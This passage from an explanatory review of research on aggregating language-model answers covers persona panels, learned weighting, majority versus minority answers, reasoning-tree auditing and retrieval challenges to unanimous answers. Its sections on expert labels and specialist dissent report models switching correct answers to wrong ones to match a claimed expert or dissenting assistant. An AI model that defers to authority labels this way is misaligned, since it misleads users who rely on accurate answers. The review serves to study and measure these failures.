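The models did better than the people individually and as a group, but the people gained more from averaging. When an algorithm learned from other headlines whom to trust on each topic (age, ethnicity or gender), the people overtook the models (last row). The people's disagreement contained correct information that a simple average had lost, and the models' disagreement contained less of it. The best groups combined people and models.

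This gain required headlines with known answers to set the weights. A researcher testing a consensus on a new question doesn't have a known answer to it, so the weights have to come from similar questions that do. Abels and Lenaerts mention personas as one way to make models more diverse, but didn't try them.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, examined which models get the most weight in such a learned vote. Fifteen language models estimated the probability of events from a prediction market. A simple statistical model learned from 160 older questions how to weight their estimates, and Douven tested it on 94 questions that were settled after all the language models' training data ended. The size of a model's weight correlated with the independence of its errors (+0.48) and hardly at all with its individual accuracy (−0.08). With only 15 models, a correlation of 0.48 could be due to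 chance.

The learned vote had a Brier score of 0.241, and the plain average had 0.313. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Always answering 50%, which takes no knowledge of the question, scores 0.25. The learned vote did only slightly better than that, and the plain average did worse.

One of Douven's formulas closely resembles the persona comparison. It subtracts Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and converts the difference back into a probability. With only these two models, it scored 0.243, almost as well as the learned vote with all fifteen. This mildly supports the idea of subtracting a less informed source's estimate from a better informed one's. But the conversion keeps every estimate between 27% and 73%, so much of the score may come from avoiding extreme estimates. An algorithm also had to search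 past predictions to find which model to subtract from which.

### Whether the dissenting personas were right

In the narrative study, the majority vote of all 31 personas on Qwen3-14B was right on 74.0% of the questions, and at least one persona was right on 99.1%. Guessing alone could explain the correct minority answers, because with two options per question, 31 coin flips would almost never all be wrong. Of the three models, gpt-oss-20b had the highest share of questions with at least one right persona (99.8%) but the least accurate majority vote (60.1%). Its personas' errors were also the least correlated, apparently because the personas were closer to guessing.

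Larger minorities are better evidence. With Qwen3-14B, at least ten of the 31 personas were right on 84.5% of the questions. So a minority of at least ten had the right answer on about 10% of all questions, or two-fifths of those the majority got wrong. The vote count doesn't distinguish these minorities from equally large ones that were wrong, so choosing between conflicting answers remains a problem.

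Answer format affects how often at least one answer is right, even on harder material. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 67 models and found that at least one was nearly always right on the multiple-choice version of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, there were some that every model got wrong.

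Ji's results give less reason to expect hidden correct answers. After the main experiment, Ji rewrote the persona prompts in seven ways and tested them on 120 new examples. The panel was wrong on 49 of these with the original prompts and with every rewrite. If each verdict were an independent coin flip, all eight would be wrong on less than one example in 200. The best rewrite told the skeptic to accept valid paraphrases and to reject unsupported claims outright. It raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.2%. With it, the panel solved every example that it solved with any other version, so combining the prompts would not have raised accuracy further. The panel had previously declined to answer on all seven examples that this rewrite corrected.

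The personas that disagreed most were told how to judge. The skeptic's prompt set a stricter standard of proof than the advocate's, and several of the practitioners' prompts named a framework to apply. Such instructions didn't always lead to disagreement, since Ji's domain expert had its own checklist and still shared most of its errors with the advocate. The nurse, the taxi driver and the other lay personas, whose prompts mostly described a character, made the same errors more often than the practitioners did.

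But an unusual standard can produce real disagreement without better answers. The feminist literary critic was the least accurate of the 31 personas, at 63.6% on average across the models. When practitioners other than the two gender-focused personas mentioned "gender roles", they were right only 42% of the time, compared with 66% when they didn't. Upravitelev and colleagues point out that these may be valid readings that the benchmark's annotators didn't share, but that defence wouldn't apply to a question with a factual answer.

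Discussion within the panel does not reliably fix this either. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that correct minorities gave way more often than incorrect ones in uniform panels, but less often in diverse panels. None of these studies tested whether a skeptic persona that rejects Philadelphia would also accept Columbia.

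## Choosing between a majority and a minority answer

When only a minority of samples contain the right answer, a model needs a reason other than the vote to pick it. In the persona method, that reason can be that the answer comes from an "expert". Several recent experiments attached such labels to answers and counted how often models followed them.

### What an expert label does

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three sets. BoolQ tests reading comprehension, StrategyQA requires several facts, and ETHICS asks for moral judgments. The prompt included a line such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO." The group of friends, experts or other language models was always unanimous. Its answer was right on a random half of the questions, so it carried no information about the correct one.

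The table shows how often models gave the wrong answer when a group of nine had endorsed it. The first row gives the range across the four models when the prompt mentioned no one else's answer.

| | BoolQ | StrategyQA | ETHICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group | 10–12% | 4–11% | 13–38% |
| Nine other language models | 16.0% | 15.5% | 38.7% |
| Nine experts | 36.5% | 39.0% | 63.9% |

Friends had about the same effect as other language models. Experts had a much larger effect, whether they were right or wrong. On BoolQ, experts who were wrong lowered accuracy by about 25 points, but experts who were right could raise it by at most 12, because the models already answered 88% to 90% of the questions correctly.

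Bajaj and Tiganj also measured the probabilities that Llama 3.3 70B assigned to "yes" and "no". On BoolQ, attributing a wrong answer to nine experts typically multiplied the odds of that answer by about 2,900, compared with 40 for nine other models and 10 for nine friends. With shifts of that size, a model that is 99% sure of the right answer becomes 97% sure of the wrong one after seeing the experts' answer, but is still 71% sure of the right one after seeing the other models' answer.

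In a second experiment, one human and one language model gave opposite answers. When the human was an expert, 81% to 95% of the tested model's changes from its original answer went towards the human's answer, depending on the question set, compared with 28% to 40% when the human was a friend. Each question appeared once with the human right and once with the human wrong, so this strong preference for the expert can't have come from telling good advice from bad.

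*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) varied the rank of the person giving the answer. The figures below show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no endorsement, for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Without an endorsement, the model's accuracy was 54.3%.

| Who endorsed an answer | Endorsed the right answer | Endorsed a wrong answer |
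|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

Accuracy rose to 92% when the physician endorsed the right answer and fell to 19% when the physician endorsed a wrong one, so the model mostly copied the physician. The model became less accurate when a student endorsed the right answer, perhaps because it treated a student's opinion as a sign of error. The researchers read the probabilities of the answer letters directly, so the model could not reason before answering. It might copy less if it worked through the question first.

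### A specialist who disagrees

The persona method is structured slightly differently, because the model usually has an answer already and the expert persona then contradicts it. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, tested this with 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle it. After the model answered, the researchers told it that another assistant had given the opposite answer. In one version they described that assistant as "specialized in" the relevant field, and in another they did not describe it.

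The middle columns show how often models changed their answers, first with the unlabelled assistant and then with the specialist. The last two rows come from a smaller set of 250 questions with somewhat different prompts.

| Model | Right at first | Changed a right answer | Changed a wrong answer | Accuracy after specialist's dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.0% | 10.0% → 16.9% | 21.6% → 28.2% | −11.0 points |
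| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 22.0% → 23.3% | 16.1% → 26.1% | −16.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7% | 12.6% → 10.2% | 20.2% → 22.6% | −6.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 10.1% → 15.5% | 57.7% → 62.0% | −2.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.7% | 8.0% → 11.4% | 48.8% → 65.6% | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.2% | 5.8% → 12.6% | 14.8% → 22.2% | −8.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2% | 1.8% → 1.4% | 18.5% → 14.8% | +0.4 |

After the specialist's dissent, every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. Most still lost accuracy, because they had far more right answers to lose. If a is the share of answers that are right at first, h the rate at which the model changes right answers and b the rate at which it changes wrong ones, then

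change in accuracy = (1 − a) × b − a × h

For GPT-4o-mini, this is 0.13 × 28.2% − 0.87 × 16.9%, a loss of 11 points. To break even, b ÷ h has to equal a ÷ (1 − a), which is 6.7 for this model, but its actual ratio was 1.7. Claude Opus 4.8 was the only model above its threshold, and it changed only seven answers, four from wrong to right and three from right to wrong.

The specialist label accounted for only part of the loss. Compared with an unlabelled dissenter, a dissenter labelled as a specialist lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 5.2 points, made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4's, and raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 2.4 points. For Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, most of the loss came from the disagreement itself.

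The label still had an effect when the dissenter gave a reason. When both sources gave the same two-sentence argument, the label made three models change their answers 4 to 6 percentage points more often. In four newer models, the average increase was 2 points.

Both this study and Bajaj and Tiganj's deliberately made the label uninformative. Tang and Lin's specialist always contradicted the model, so it was right only when the model was wrong. A real specialist who objected mostly to actual mistakes would deserve more weight. There is less reason to give an expert persona extra weight, because the same model writes both answers and the persona rarely adds knowledge. If the model must then choose between an expert persona's answer and a public persona's, the prompt should present both answers without their labels.

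Tang and Lin also tried telling models to revise only if the excerpt supported the change. In a test on three models, this instruction reduced right-to-wrong changes from 171 to 76. Their counts add up to 45 wrong-to-right changes with the instruction, compared with 39 without it. The models still lost more correct answers than they gained. The instruction helped less when the dissenter offered an argument.

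### Comparing reasoning where it splits

AgentAuditor is a more elaborate way to direct a model to the evidence. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, designed it for groups of agents, which are copies of a model that each write out a solution. It replaces the final vote with these steps:

1. It cuts each solution into short steps, such as a single calculation or claim.
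2. It merges the solutions into a tree. Steps with similar meanings share a node, and a step that matches nothing starts a new branch.
3. At each fork, it collects the steps that the solutions have in common and the next few steps on each branch.
4. A model called the auditor picks a branch. It checks the facts and arithmetic, the logic, the conditions of the problem and any added assumptions, and it prefers concise reasoning.
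5. The process repeats at the next fork until it reaches a final answer. It can also keep several branches open, in case the auditor makes an early mistake.

In one example, six friends each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has 8, so the group needs 36 ÷ 12 = 3 cheese pizzas and 24 ÷ 8 = 3 pepperoni pizzas, or six in total. One agent added the cheese and pepperoni slices together before dividing, although the two kinds of pizza have different numbers of slices. Another counted the host, Kate, as a seventh eater. Both solutions read smoothly as a whole, but each error is easy to see at the step where that solution differs from the others.

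Yang and colleagues also trained the auditor on forks where one branch led to the right answer and another to a wrong one. They balanced these examples so that the auditor couldn't succeed by always choosing the more popular branch.

Unlike most studies, this study separately scored the questions where a minority answer was correct. The table covers GSM8K (grade-school math problems) and AMC (competition math problems). The ordinary judge read the complete solutions and picked one, while the solver worked the problem out again.

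| | GSM8K: minority right | GSM8K: majority right | AMC: minority right | AMC: majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary judge | 6.70% | 89.60% | 72.73% | 83.33% |
| Solver | 34.65% | 76.87% | 3.64% | 75.00% |
| AgentAuditor | 65.35% | 97.28% | 81.82% | 91.67% |

On GSM8K, the judge nearly always sided with wrong majorities and rejected a tenth of correct ones. AgentAuditor's percentages are consistent with overturning a wrong majority on 66 of 101 questions and a correct one on 4 of 147. The 147 are probably only the questions where some agent disagreed, because GSM8K has over 1,300 test questions and the majority was right on more than 80% of them.

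The AMC result is less impressive than it looks because the percentages fit 9 rescues out of 11 for AgentAuditor and 8 out of 11 for the judge, a difference of one question. The solver's 3.64% doesn't match any whole number of rescues out of 11 and may be a misprint for 36.4%, which would be 4 out of 11.

Math problems suit this method because a wrong step is often visibly wrong. Factual questions are harder. If one solution gives Philadelphia as the capital of Pennsylvania and another gives Harrisburg, the auditor has little to check them against except its own memory, which may contain the same error.

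Yang and colleagues ran tests on two sets of factual questions, using three agents and giving the auditor no new information. On 3,000 questions from the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, the majority vote was right 59.9% of the time. The counts below are approximate, calculated from their percentages.

| | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge | 152 | 192 | −40 |
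| AgentAuditor, untrained | 105 | 73 | +32 |
| AgentAuditor, trained | 137 | 32 | +105 |

The judge recovered the most minority answers but was also the only method that lowered accuracy. A recovery rate alone can therefore be misleading. For example, *PoTRE* (2026) reports that a model reading all the agents' reasoning recovered 22% to 41% of outvoted right answers. That test included only questions where the vote was wrong, so it couldn't measure how often the same model would have rejected a correct majority answer.

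Most of the errors could not have been corrected by any method that chooses among existing answers, because no agent had given the right one. This was the case for 76% of the TriviaQA questions that the vote got wrong and 83% of those in MuSiQue, the other factual set.

### When every sample agrees

If all the samples give the same wrong answer, there is no minority answer to recover. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) looked for ways to detect such cases in medical questions. Their main model, the small open Qwen3-8B, answered each MedQA question eight times. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions and were wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On MedXpertQA, a harder set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

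The researchers challenged each unanimous answer in three steps:

1. The model wrote two to four search queries for evidence against the answer.
2. The system used them to retrieve up to eight documents from a medical library.
3. The model answered eight more times with the documents in the prompt. The prompt asked it to re-examine the answer critically, but to change it only if the evidence justified that.

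An answer counted as overturned if it no longer had a majority among the eight new answers. To find out what caused the changes, the researchers also removed the documents, replaced them with unrelated ones, or kept them and made the instruction neutral.

| What the prompt contained | Wrong consensus overturned | Right consensus overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to re-examine, no documents | 0.0% | 0.0% |
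| Instruction and unrelated documents | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Counter-evidence with a neutral instruction | 12.0% | 3.6% |
| Counter-evidence and instruction to re-examine | 14.0% | 4.2% |

The instruction by itself changed none of the 746 answers. In Tang and Lin's study, models often changed their answers when another assistant disagreed, even without new evidence. One likely reason for the difference is that the other assistant gave a specific alternative, whereas the instruction only cast doubt on the existing answer. The models and prompts also differed.

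In one case, a patient developed pneumonia after spending a week in hospital following a stroke. All eight sampled answers were *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia outside hospitals. The search queries were about pneumonia caught in hospital, and all eight answers generated with the retrieved documents were *Staphylococcus aureus*, which was correct. No method of choosing among the original answers could have found this, because none of them was correct.

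The counter-evidence overturned 14 of the 100 wrong answers and 27 of the 646 right ones, so wrong answers were more than three times as likely to change. Adopting every change would still have made the system less accurate, even if all 14 wrong answers had been corrected. With two other models and two other question sets, wrong answers were again more likely to change than right ones, but Llama-3.1-8B also changed up to 28% of its right answers.

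Wang and colleagues therefore use the challenge to decide when the system should decline to answer. The consensus was wrong 34% of the time (14 of 41) when the challenge overturned it, compared with 12% when it survived. An overturned consensus is a useful warning, but it misses 86 of the 100 errors. When they also checked whether the eight explanations supported each other, the system could answer 55% of the unanimous questions with an error rate of 9.0%.

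### Rescues and losses

The same arithmetic applies to any rule that can replace a majority answer. Its net gain is the number of wrong answers it corrects minus the number of right answers it makes wrong. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, the majority is right on 850 and a minority is right on 60. A rule that recovers half of the 60, a good rate by the standards above, but overturns 5% of the 850 gains 30 right answers and loses about 43.

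| | Questions | What the rule does | Effect on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 850 | Overturns 5% | −42.5 |
| Minority right | 60 | Rescues half | +30 |
| Nobody right | 90 | Nothing it can fix | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | −12.5 |

Accuracy falls from 85% to 83.75%. The rule would break even if it overturned 3.5% of the correct majority answers (30 ÷ 850). A rule that recovered all 60 correct minority answers would break even at 7.1%. If the minority were right in as small a share of the majority's errors as on MuSiQue, there would be about 25 answers to recover instead of 60, and even a rule that recovered them all would have to overturn less than 3% of the correct majority answers to improve accuracy.

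Overturning the majority answer can improve accuracy if it is done cautiously. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) examined debates between three agents, which ended in a two-to-one split on 39.1% of questions. The dissenter was right in 25.5% of those splits, so always siding with the dissenter would have been a bad policy. The study trained a small classifier on records of the debates to decide when to overturn the vote. The classifier made 39 right changes and 9 wrong ones, which raised accuracy by 1.7 points, but it recovered only about a fifth of the correct minority answers. An ordinary model judge lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

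Ma and Zhang compared several sources of new answers on their competition math questions. They replaced the majority answer only when at least six of eight new attempts agreed on a different one. Further reasoning by the same model changed fewer than 1% of the wrong votes. Having the model write programs and running them corrected 2.6 wrong answers per 100 questions and replaced no correct ones with wrong ones. In a smaller test with one model, running the programs produced 15 changes, though on only five different questions, and raised accuracy by 3.3 points. Asking the model to predict the programs' output instead produced no changes. This suggests that the benefit came from computation the model could not reliably do itself.

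A second, stronger model rescued more answers, but Ma and Zhang found no clear benefit over using the stronger model alone.

### When a persona gap should prompt a check

When an expert persona disagrees with the majority, switching to its answer is justified only if doing so has corrected more answers than it has made wrong on similar questions with known answers. Kim, Yang and Jung's personas corrected only somewhat more answers than they made wrong on three tasks, and made far more wrong than they corrected on a fourth. With differences this small on most tasks, a researcher would need a large set of test questions, including a realistic share where the popular answer is right, to know whether following the persona helps.

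The persona can be much less reliable if its dissents are checked rather than simply adopted. In the example of 1,000 questions, siding with the expert persona whenever it dissents produces 30 rescues and 42.5 losses, a net loss of 12.5 right answers. If someone instead looks up each disputed question and settles 90% of them correctly, there are 27 rescues and about 4 losses, a net gain of about 23. Checking breaks even if it settles 59% of the disputes correctly (42.5 ÷ 72.5).

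The persona would also dissent on some of the 90 questions that nobody got right. That means more answers to look up, but a lookup can correct these too, as the documents did in the pneumonia case.

A check has to bring in information the model did not already have, such as a reference work, retrieved documents or the output of a program. Asking the model to reconsider, or telling it that an expert disagrees, doesn't count. For the Philadelphia question, a list of state capitals is enough, and the same list would stop the expert persona from wrongly rejecting Columbia.

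The number of questions to check depends on how serious an error would be. In the example, the persona gap narrows the search to about 73 of the 910 questions on which some sample was right, but it misses the other 30 where a minority was right. When a mistake would be serious, as in medicine, agreement between the personas is not enough reason to skip the check.
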